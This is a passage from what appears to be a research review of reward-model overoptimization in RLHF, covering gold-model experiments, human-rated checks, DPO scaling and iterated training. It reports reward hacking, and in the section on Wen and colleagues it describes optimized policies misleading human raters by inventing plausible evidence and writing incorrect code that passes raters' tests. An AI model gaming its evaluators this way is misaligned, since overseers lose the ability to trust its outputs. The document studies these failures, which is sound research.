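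The last row matters most for gold-model studies. In the simulated pipeline, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent. When people judged what appears to be the same policy, it did no better than its starting point, even though the simulated annotators had ranked the methods correctly. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the simulator that reproduces overoptimization more faithfully also trains worse models. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a policy that people will use.

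### The conflict with the 2022 experiment

Exact labels do not prevent overoptimization, since the curves of Gao and colleagues peaked even with them. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found best-of-n overoptimization hard to observe without label flips, so it used 25 percent noise to make it visible. The same 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the policies with and without flips.

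| | Gao and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 labels | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy size | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion |
| Training comparisons | 90,000 in the main runs | 10,000 | 46,000 |
| Largest best-of-n | 60,000 (10 nats) | 1,024 (5.9 nats) | 12,500 (8.4 nats) |
| Score | Average gold score | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Average gold score |
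| Decline | Clear | None | Hard to see |

The amount of data cannot explain why the decline disappeared, because proxies trained on fewer comparisons overoptimized more in the 2022 experiment, and both later studies used fewer comparisons than that experiment. But it may explain why noise brought the decline back. With a quarter of the labels flipped, 10,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones for near-even pairs, and less for lopsided pairs. In 2022, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. That threshold comes from different models, so the match is only suggestive, but it is consistent with noise acting like a reduction in data.

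Proxy size could explain the GPT-4 result. The proxies of Dubois and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter policy and were larger than any proxy in the 2022 experiment, where larger proxies peaked later. Size does not explain the third column, because the proxies there are within the 2022 size range.

Both later studies also stopped best-of-n earlier, which can determine whether overoptimization is visible. Under the 2022 formula with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the illustrative values used earlier, the decline is obvious by n = 1,000. With b = 0.2, the peak moves to a KL distance of 6.25 nats, just beyond the 5.9 nats of best-of-1024, so an experimenter who stopped there would see no decline. A small improvement in the proxy can therefore make overoptimization seem absent when it would otherwise have been clear.

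The experiments differ least in their scorers. In all three, the labeller and the scorer had the same preferences, so shared errors could hide problems. The measures do differ, because a win rate records only whether an answer beats the reference, not how badly it loses. If 5 percent of a policy's answers became terrible, the average gold score could drop sharply while the win rate fell by at most five points. Using a win rate may have hidden some damage in the GPT-4 plot, but it cannot explain the third column, which uses average gold scores.

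The evidence establishes that noise makes overoptimization appear sooner, because both later studies changed the noise while keeping the proxy size, amount of data and range of n the same. The evidence does not show whether proxy size or range of optimization explains why there was no decline with GPT-4 labels. Finding out would require continuing the noise-free runs with 7-billion-parameter proxies until the curve turned downward or sampling became impractical. Dubois and colleagues plotted their PPO runs against proxy reward instead of KL distance, so it is unclear where those runs fall on the 2022 curves.

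Exact labels probably delay the peak in gold reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, some of the individual noise-free proxies overoptimized under best-of-n, although the average over five proxies hid it. A gold-model study that uses exact labels and a short range of optimization may therefore report that a method is safe when further optimization would lower the gold reward. Flipping 25 percent of the labels avoids that mistake, but how far it moves the peak depends on the chosen flip rate, so developers can't use the peak's position to decide when to stop optimizing when labels come from real people.

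### Newer models as annotators

Newer models far outperform those used as annotators in the 2023 study. Results from 2025 and 2026 show where simulated annotators now do well and badly, but these results cover narrow tasks, and their agreement figures are not comparable with one another or with the 65 percent above.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of replies to dementia patients, and preferences derived from a language model matched the majority on 81.3 percent of pairs. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of interface design, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 reached 0.40 against the human majority, and 0.48 with one added sentence telling it to judge conservatively. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, while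 expert annotators reached 0.72 with one another. A small change to a simulated annotator's prompt can therefore alter what an experiment treats as human preference.

A model can agree with the majority more often without imitating a crowd any better. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) points out that the same language model makes every evaluation, while each person has their own preferences, so we would expect the model to be more consistent. A recent model used alone would probably resemble the single GPT-4 prompt of 2023, with high agreement and little variation.

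Instead of flipping labels uniformly, a study could add noise where models disagree with one another. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested whether such disagreement tracks human uncertainty, using 100 pairs of corrected sentences and four human annotators. Where the annotators reached a consensus, unanimous model labels matched it 77.4 percent of the time (about 24 of 31 pairs), and labels from a split vote matched it 57.9 percent of the time (about 11 of 19). The direction is plausible, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

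Models seem to predict human ratings least reliably where people disagree most. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language-model judge matched the most common rating more often when more people had chosen it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared average human scores with scores from reward models and language-model judges on the examples that people disputed most. When it ranked examples by how often pairs of annotators disagreed, no correlation between human and model scores exceeded 0.34. On such examples, a simulated annotator predicts even the average opinion poorly, and flipping its labels at random adds no information about which people would disagree or why.

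## Checks with human raters

A gold model's curve is evidence about human preference only if human raters would have produced a similar curve for the same policies. Few groups have tested this. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at Anthropic in 2022 had people judge policies at several strengths of optimization, and Dubois and colleagues did the same in 2023 with the human-labelled arm of AlpacaFarm. The models are old, but these experiments are still the most direct test of the method. They also raise the question of how far human ratings can be trusted, since raters make mistakes that optimization can exploit.

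### Reddit summaries, from 4 to 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues optimized 1.3-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The proxy was an early version of their reward model, also with 1.3 billion parameters. The label counts in their appendix add up to about 47,000 comparisons for it. They varied the strength of optimization through the KL penalty β, and penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from their starting point. The most heavily optimized policy whose summaries they printed reached 250 nats. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own, and the researchers plotted the labelers' preferences beside the proxy's predictions.

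The plot shows the rise and fall of human preference mentioned earlier, and the printed examples clearly show the failure. A post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by complaints that were not in the post. Summaries of unrelated posts repeat the same stock phrases, misspellings included. People can reject such text without training, and a larger gold model would probably reject it too. Human raters and gold models are therefore more likely to disagree near the peak, where the faults are smaller.

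The researchers published this curve as a plot, without a table of values or the number of comparisons behind each point. Their list of training data includes 981 comparisons between reference summaries and the policy at 3.8 nats, 215 at 9.4 nats and 208 at 19 nats. These may be the comparisons in the plot. If so, the standard errors are about 1.6 points for the first policy and 3.5 points for the other two.

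The optimized policies that contributed to the proxy's training data were at most 3.2 nats from their starting points, so the proxy had little chance to learn what was wrong with heavily optimized summaries. The researchers then collected labels on the new policies, including more than 4,000 comparisons that involved the policy at 19 nats, and trained their final reward models on the enlarged data. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy optimized against the final model ended at 18 nats, and labelers preferred its summaries to the references 61 percent of the time. A distance of 18 nats is therefore not too far if the proxy was trained on text from that region.

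The group also ran a human-rated check on best-of-n, with n up to 2,048 (6.6 nats). They selected summaries with three reward models and with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE peaked sooner than the reward models, at a much lower preference rate, and then declined much faster. The cruder proxy therefore failed earlier under human ratings, as it does in gold-model studies. However, the check compared two kinds of proxy and did not test how a reward model's size relates to its peak.

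### Conversations rated by crowdworkers

Two years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, optimized Anthropic models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained their proxies on the choices of crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. They checked the proxies both with a second reward model and with people.

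The first check was the split experiment mentioned earlier, with about 70,000 comparisons in each half. The proxy and held-out reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the held-out model's scores were lower. Larger proxies withstood more optimization. Bai and colleagues did not consider this conclusive, since both models might fail in the same way. The policies in these runs were also limited to 32 tokens per response, so they had little room for the familiar failure of gaining reward by writing more.

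The researchers tested snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter policy, taken during training, with human raters. A crowdworker talked to two models at once, picked the better reply at each turn, and continued the conversation from that reply. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. A lead of 174 points on this scale corresponds to one point of reward-model score, or a 73 percent win rate. The ratings rose substantially during training but fell well short of what the proxy had predicted. The researchers mention no downturn in the ratings when describing the results, and they don't give the number of comparisons per snapshot when describing the method.

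Not all of the shortfall was overoptimization, because part of it came from the measurement. The proxy had scored single replies to conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the snapshots. When Bai and colleagues ran the proxy on the crowdworkers' own conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. They also suspected that adding up score differences becomes unreliable across large gaps. If policy A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, the prediction that A leads C by four may be too confident. Comparing the proxy's choices with its scores showed that this second effect was small. The remaining discrepancy came from the proxy's real error about what people preferred. Gold-model studies avoid the first problem because the gold model and the proxy usually score the same responses. A gap between a proxy and human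 ratings is therefore not directly comparable with a gap between a proxy and a gold score.

With best-of-n sampling, crowdworkers' preference for the output of a 52-billion-parameter model rose as n went from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Bai and colleagues put the KL divergence at n = 64 at 4.2 nats, but that is log 64 alone, and the formula used earlier gives 3.2 nats. Human preference could easily peak beyond that point, especially with a 52-billion-parameter proxy.

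Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the training data, while helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. Harmlessness had been optimized too far, while helpfulness probably still had room to improve. A single curve averaging the two scores could have kept rising, which would have hidden the failure.

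Finally, the group tested whether fresh labels help. Gao and colleagues later used their formula to predict the benefit but did not test it. The group trained two policies on the same amount of data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's data came entirely from the starting model, while the other's was an even mixture that included best-of-n outputs and outputs from already optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is human evidence that fresh labels from optimized policies help, though a single comparison cannot test the predicted size of the benefit.

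### What a few hundred comparisons can resolve

A win rate p estimated from n independent comparisons has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 800 comparisons and a win rate near 50 percent, this is 1.8 points. Dubois and colleagues had standard errors of about the same size. Suppose that a researcher wants to distinguish a true win rate of 55 percent from 50 percent, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The number of comparisons needed is

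n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

That is enough to test one policy against a fixed benchmark of 50 percent. A decline is harder to detect because it is a difference between two measured win rates, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a drop from a peak of 60 percent to 55 percent takes about 1,530 comparisons per policy, and detecting a drop to 58 percent takes about 9,500 per policy.

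Earlier sections used an invented best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.3, whose gold score peaks at 0.83 and falls to 0.66 at n = 1,000. If those scores were on the Bradley–Terry scale, and every answer had the average score, people would prefer the policy to its starting point 69.6 percent of the time at the peak and 65.9 percent at n = 1,000. With 800 comparisons for each policy, a test would detect that decline only about a third of the time. The decline would be obvious with a gold model, which can score thousands of prompts for almost nothing. By n = 60,000 the win rate would fall to 54 percent, and 800 human comparisons would be plenty to detect the drop.

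A human-rated curve that looks flat after its peak is consistent with a gold-model curve that slopes gently down, because a small human study can miss a gentle decline.

Researchers need fewer human ratings if they compare two optimized policies directly. If the policies win 60 and 55 percent of the time against a common reference, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the first would beat the second about 55 percent of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 750 comparisons instead of more than 3,000. This reduction depends on preferences being consistent across opponents. Bai and colleagues doubted this for large differences, but it is more plausible for two neighbouring points on a curve.

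Optimization can also make the raters' task harder. Labelers agreed 70.8 percent of the time when comparing two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model of Stiennon and colleagues. When both summaries came from the optimized policy of the same size, agreement fell to 60.4 percent, with a standard error of 5.9 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 69.7 to 62.3 percent. Part of the decline is probably because the optimized policy's summaries were so similar to one another.

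Under the earlier model, in which raters err independently, a label on a near-even comparison carries 2A − 1 times as much information as a perfect label, where A is the rate at which two raters agree. When agreement falls from 70.8 to 60.4 percent, this fraction falls from 0.42 to 0.21, so the researcher would need about twice as many comparisons for the same precision. The factor of two is uncertain because the 60.4 percent agreement rate is a rough estimate.

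Human raters can also change over a long project. Stiennon and colleagues worried that labelers' criteria would drift, so they repeated a comparison between the supervised model and the reference summaries in most batches. The result stayed roughly constant. Bai and colleagues did not keep a fixed pool of crowdworkers and thought the quality of their workers had probably improved. A gold model applies the same standard throughout, which is an advantage when comparing points measured months apart.

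### Where the human and gold curves can be compared

The heights of win-rate and gold-score curves are not comparable, because a win rate cannot exceed 100 percent and a gold score has no ceiling. It is more useful to compare the KL distance at which each curve peaks and the distance at which the optimized policy is no better than its starting point, since these depend much less on the vertical scale. These distances can still differ between the curves if a few terrible answers lower the average gold score but barely change the win rate.

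In the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues, the score peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value at log d = a/b, where d is the square root of the KL distance. The KL distance at the return is therefore e², or about 7.4, times the KL distance at the peak, whatever a and b are. Stiennon and colleagues had a policy at 250 nats whose summaries people almost certainly liked less than those of the starting policy. If human preference followed the formula, it peaked at no more than 34 nats.

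This loose bound is consistent with OpenAI's 2022 statement that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reaches about 10 nats before true quality starts to fall. That statement may partly reflect the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. The two studies also controlled distance differently, since Stiennon and colleagues varied the KL penalty, while most of the gold-scored runs used none.

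| Human-rated experiment | Largest distance | What raters' preferences did |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO on summaries | 250 nats | Rose, then fell until the proxy's scores ran against them |
| Stiennon and colleagues, best-of-n on summaries | 6.6 nats | Peaked earlier and lower with ROUGE than with reward models |
| Bai and colleagues, best-of-n on dialogue | 3.2 nats | Rose throughout |
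| Bai and colleagues, PPO on dialogue | Typically under 100 nats | Rose substantially, but less than the proxy predicted |

Bai and colleagues used a 52-billion-parameter proxy, more than eight times the size of the 2022 gold model. If larger proxies peak later, that would explain why their ratings rose without a reported decline, but the two studies also differ in task, data and raters. They agreed more closely on the proxy's own score, which both found grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. That measurement involves neither human raters nor a gold model, so it doesn't test whether one can replace the other.

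The human data support the general shape of gold-model curves, in which the gold score rises and then falls but the proxy score does not show the fall. They do not test the formula. Both human studies came before it, and neither has enough precisely measured points to distinguish it from other curves with one peak.

Recent studies of overoptimization do not appear to rely on a newer human-rated curve. When Aouad and colleagues reviewed the literature in September 2026, they named the 2022 gold-model experiment as the closest empirical precursor to their work. They also used gold models in their own experiments, as did Wang, Du and colleagues. Somebody may have published a human-rated curve for a 2025 or 2026 model, but the evidence discussed here is from 2020 to 2023, when policies were much weaker and their failures perhaps easier to see.

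### When approval rises and correctness does not

The checks described so far treat the raters' verdict as the standard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested that standard on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The second was a set of programming problems with hidden tests. The researchers used PPO to optimize 7-billion-parameter policies from the Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder families.

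The study used two proxies for the reading task. One was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the proxy imitated what raters do. In a pilot study, raters typically ran a couple of simple tests, so the proxy rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

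Raters then judged answers from before and after optimization without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. They judged answers to 250 questions per task and were paid more for correct verdicts. Approval rose after optimization, but correctness barely increased in any of the three settings.

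| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, which keeps the comparison fair if one policy answers harder questions correctly. In the first setting, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

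That row also shows a second failure, an increase in rejections of correct answers. Let x be the increase in wrong answers approved and y the increase in right answers rejected, both as shares of all answers. If correctness did not change, approval rose by x − y = 6.0 points and the error rate by x + y = 15.6 points, so x = 10.8 and y = 4.8. Nearly a third of the additional errors were therefore rejections of correct answers. In the other two settings, almost all of the additional errors were approvals of wrong answers.

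The samples are small, with 250 answers per policy. The standard error of a difference in approval is about 4.4 points if the two sets of judgments are independent, so the 6.0-point rise alone could be due to chance. The changes in error rate are larger. Wen and colleagues also compared each rater's errors before and after optimization, and 71 to 90 percent of raters made more errors afterward, depending on the setting. The paired tests gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading settings and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten raters.

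Lower effort does not explain the errors, since raters used the full three minutes for both reading policies and spent slightly longer on the optimized programs than on the originals (558 seconds against 540). Their comments and the outputs suggest that changes in the answers caused the errors. The optimized reading policy invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The optimized programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every one of the three to five tests a rater wrote, which the policy had never seen. In one example, the optimized program fooled the rater and the original did not, although the optimized program passed 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests and the original passed 58.3 percent.

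Wen and colleagues also optimized policies directly for correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause is therefore the proxy's flaws rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits restrict how far the result extends. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Raters with an hour would presumably do better. Still, many real preference labels come from people who spend no more time than this. Raters in the summarization study had an easier job, because the posts were at most 512 tokens long and they could check a summary against the whole text. The time-limited study also measured policies only before and after training, so there is no way to tell whether approval and correctness separated gradually or late.

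### What raters overlook

People choosing the better of two answers weigh some faults too lightly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall preference scores with judgments of particular kinds of error. The overall scores reflected many kinds of error but under-represented factual mistakes and inconsistency. Annotators also judged answers generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. They preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on preference scores increases assertiveness disproportionately. The length-penalty experiment of Lamparth and colleagues suggests that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2023.

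Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have discovered with a click. Their choices matched the researchers' only about 63 percent of the time. The reward models trained on these choices had a related weakness. In a separate set of test comparisons, their most confident mistakes involved an honest admission of ignorance paired with a polished answer that contained subtle errors.

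Surprising human ratings can also be right. Reference summaries are commonly treated as the correct answers, but Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The researchers examined the 20 cases out of 143 where the labelers most strongly favored the first three sentences. In 13 of them the reference summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article.

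These faults add a third gap to the proxy-gold and gold-human gaps. Let T be the quality that a well-informed judge with enough time would assign to a response. Then

P − T = (P − G) + (G − H) + (H − T)

A check with raters compares the proxy directly with H, so it measures the sum of the first two gaps. Neither this check nor a gold-model study measures the third gap, between what raters approve (H) and what is good (T). In Wen and colleagues' experiment, H rose by 6 to 14 points while T barely moved.

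A gold model fitted to hurried labels would learn the same tolerance for confident mistakes. Its score would rise with the raters' approval, and their agreement would look like a successful validation. The programming proxy shows how convincing this can be. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness.

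Agreement between a gold model and human raters is good evidence about short summaries but weak evidence about long arguments, code or medical advice. Where answers can be checked, researchers can add questions with known answers to the evaluation with little extra work. Tone, tact and clarity can't be checked this way, so the quality of the human check depends on how carefully people look. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed.

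## The same curves with other gold models and judges

Human-rated curves are too few and too old to settle whether true quality generally rises and then falls. Later studies changed the 2022 experiment's policy, optimizer, proxy training schedule and scoring model. Most found a decline, though at very different distances, and a 2026 study found a plateau.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

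Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives skip the separate reward model. They start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Researchers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The policy generates nothing during training and no model scores its outputs, so there is no obvious proxy to exploit.

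*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether such methods overoptimize anyway. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They used three losses at seven values of β for each size, which produced 63 policies. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, the IPO loss penalizes any departure from a fixed margin, and the SLiC loss stops falling once the margin is wide enough. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones for 256 posts.

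Win rates rose and then fell with KL distance under all three losses. Loosely constrained policies usually did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data and got worse from there. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The pattern was similar for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with DPO and SLiC on dialogue comparisons from Bai and colleagues. Each win rate on the summaries has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single drop means little, and the evidence is the pattern across dozens of policies.

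I give this result more weight than another gold-model curve because people supplied the labels and a different kind of judge scored the results. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had also found that summaries improved and then got worse under PPO. Both kinds of judge therefore found that quality rose and then fell on this task, but nobody has checked whether they would put the peak in the same place.

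The 2022 reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL distance. But a parabola in d fitted about as well, and apart from a possible constant term, it is the 2022 formula for best-of-n. The fits are therefore evidence for a single hump in d, but not for one formula over the other. The reinforcement learning formula also suits a win rate poorly, because it equals zero at the start of training, when the untrained policy already wins some comparisons.

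A decline that occurs without a reward model needs a different explanation. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the starting policy gives equal probability. The data contain one comparison that A won against B and one that B won against A. The loss depends only on the gap between the implied scores of A and B, and is lowest when that gap is zero. The gap is zero for a policy that gives A and B 50 percent each, but also for one that gives them 1 percent each and C 98 percent, even though no comparison includes C. The researchers trained a small network on an artificial task with a single comparison, and training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

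### Retraining the proxy in rounds

In ordinary RLHF, developers can collect fresh labels on the policy's new outputs and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues predicted that covering a distance d in k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score, and asked others to check the assumptions. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds but did not fit the formula to their results.

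Their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, a new proxy was trained on the labels, and PPO optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps. Most configurations had eight random seeds.

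In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances, as long as the policy restarted from its original state each round. The best recipe trained the proxy on the labels from all rounds so far. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained under every recipe.

The shrinking gains are consistent with a logarithm, which in units of b·d should add 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But almost any curve that levels off would look similar over four rounds, and the best recipe breaks both assumptions behind the formula. Gao and colleagues assumed that a and b stay constant and that each round continues from where the last one ended. Wolf and colleagues' best policies started over each round, and their proxies had 4,000 comparisons by the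 last round instead of 1,000, which would change both coefficients. In 2022, proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had barely beaten chance, so some of the early improvement may come from having enough data.

Wolf and colleagues can partly separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of having more labels. In two other recipes, they kept the proxy's training set the same size, using either only the newest labels or a sample from every round. Both recipes prevented the collapse, though neither did as well as training on all the accumulated labels. Fresh labels therefore help even when the training set doesn't grow, which agrees with the human comparison by Bai and colleagues.

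The recipe closest to the process the formula describes, in which each round continued from the previous round's policy, did worst. The policy overoptimized in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. This doesn't refute the formula, because the formula divides one distance into short steps, while every round here ran for the full 6,000 steps. If one round goes past the point where d(a − b·log d) turns negative, adding more rounds of the same length makes the predicted total worse. A fair test would stop each round before its gold score peaks, and I know of no such test.

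Wolf and colleagues conclude that the proxies "increasingly approximate ground-truth preferences". In their experiment the ground truth is the gold model, so the gap between the proxies and the gold model can close while the gap between the gold model and human preferences stays the same or grows.

### A plateau instead of a fall

Wang, Du and colleagues got a different result in 2026 when they optimized small Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama proxies for 600 steps, with a KL penalty of β = 0.005. The proxy score climbed steadily while the gold score leveled off. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370, and its later change was too small to distinguish from zero. The capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

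The table gives the capture index for each combination at a KL distance of 4 nats, close to the limit of their best-of-n runs, and at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Policy and proxy | Best-of-n, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
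| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

A negative value means that the gold score rose more than the proxy score. The early gains from reinforcement learning were therefore mostly real in three of the four combinations, and the false share grew later. The Llama policies ended with the highest values. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the weaker Llama starting policy, which they think left less real quality to gain. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, in which the policy with the lower starting score gained more.

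The researchers measured each decline as the highest point of the smoothed gold curve minus the average of its last three points. Smoothing matters because the maximum of many noisy points is biased upward. In simulations with no true decline, the measured decline was 0.09 standard deviations without smoothing and 0.02 with it. In the real runs, the decline measured with smoothing was between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations.

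The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. An exploratory run with a looser penalty of 0.001 lost 0.067, while runs at 0.01 and 0.05 lost at most 0.007, indistinguishable from zero. The direction makes sense, but the tighter settings had one seed each. The loss in the looser run also falls within the range of 0.00 to 0.10 that the standard penalty produced across combinations, so I wouldn't infer a dose-response relationship from these runs.

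A rough calculation does suggest that the penalty had some effect. The Qwen policies ended 112 and 119 nats from their starting point, and at that distance the standard penalty subtracts about 0.6 standard deviations of reward. This cancelled a good part of the Qwen policy's gain in proxy score against the Qwen proxy, which was about 2. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 would have cancelled only about 0.12.

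The plateau was not the highest quality the policy could reach. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained the same Qwen policy directly on the gold score, it reached 2.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.67 for the policy trained on the proxy. The Gemma judges preferred the gold-trained policy's answers to the starting policy's in 75.7 percent of comparisons, and the proxy-trained policy's in 66.6 percent. But these win rates cover only the final policies, so they can't show whether quality, as the judges see it, levelled off or had already begun to fall.

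With best-of-n, the gold score showed no downturn up to n = 256, a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats. If the 2022 formula holds, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), so the lack of a downturn implies that a is more than about 4.3 times b. Gao and colleagues went to n = 60,000, so most of their range remains untested here.

### Why one curve falls and another levels off

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them isolates a cause.

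| | Gao and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues, first round | Wang, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None in the main runs | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Proxy parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | 70 or 160 million | 1 to 1.7 billion |
| Proxy's training comparisons | 90,000 in the main runs | 1,000 | 3,000 (Qwen) or 20,000 (Llama) |
| Gold model | 6 billion | 7 billion | Two of 8 billion, averaged |
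| Gold score under reinforcement learning | Rises, then falls | Turns negative past about 200 nats | Levels off |

The penalties can't be compared directly, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. Still, a β of 0.0001 subtracts 0.02 points at 200 nats, which is almost nothing unless the proxy's scores are tiny. The first round of Wolf and colleagues was close to an unpenalized run, and so were the 2022 runs. The plateau also resembles what Gao and colleagues saw when they did apply a penalty. The gold score settled, and the proxy score was higher than in an unpenalized run at the same distance. This suggests that a penalty can hide a decline in the gold score by keeping the policy from reaching it, without making the proxy more reliable.

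Distance alone can't explain the difference. The Llama policies of Wang, Du and colleagues ended 179 and 261 nats from their starting point, as far out as the policies that collapsed in the other study. But KL distance adds up over the tokens of a response, so the same total means a smaller change per token in a longer answer. Those Llama answers averaged 308 and 553 tokens, or about half a nat per token, and the Qwen policies moved less than 0.3 nats per token. Wolf and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, so 200 nats is at least 0.8 per token. The ruined Reddit summaries at 250 nats had fewer than 48 tokens, so they had moved more than 5 nats per token. This order is consistent with damage depending on the change per token, but it rests on my own arithmetic across three studies, and optimization also changes length.

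Proxy strength probably also matters. A 70-million-parameter proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons is a hundredth of the gold model's size and has far too little data, whereas the proxies of Wang, Du and colleagues predicted the gold models' choices on held-out pairs about 80 percent of the time. In the 2022 formulas, a better proxy has a later peak, so a strong proxy combined with a moderate penalty could produce a plateau even if the underlying law has a peak further out.

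Whether the gold score drops under optimization can also depend on the choice of gold model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The gold score hardly dropped as n increased in best-of-n sampling when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it dropped noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15 percent of the labels flipped.

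Best-of-n selects answers without using the gold model, so for any proxy that appears in both comparisons, only the scorer changed. Scores plateaued under one gold model and declined under the other. The researchers attribute the decline to Goodhart effects more complex than noise. They may be right, but some of it could equally come from the noisier gold model scoring good answers too low. The plateau could also be misleading, since the gold model and all the proxies had the same starting model and mostly the same labels. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with a single gold model. Averaging two from different families, as Wang, Du and colleagues did, gives some protection against one model's quirks.

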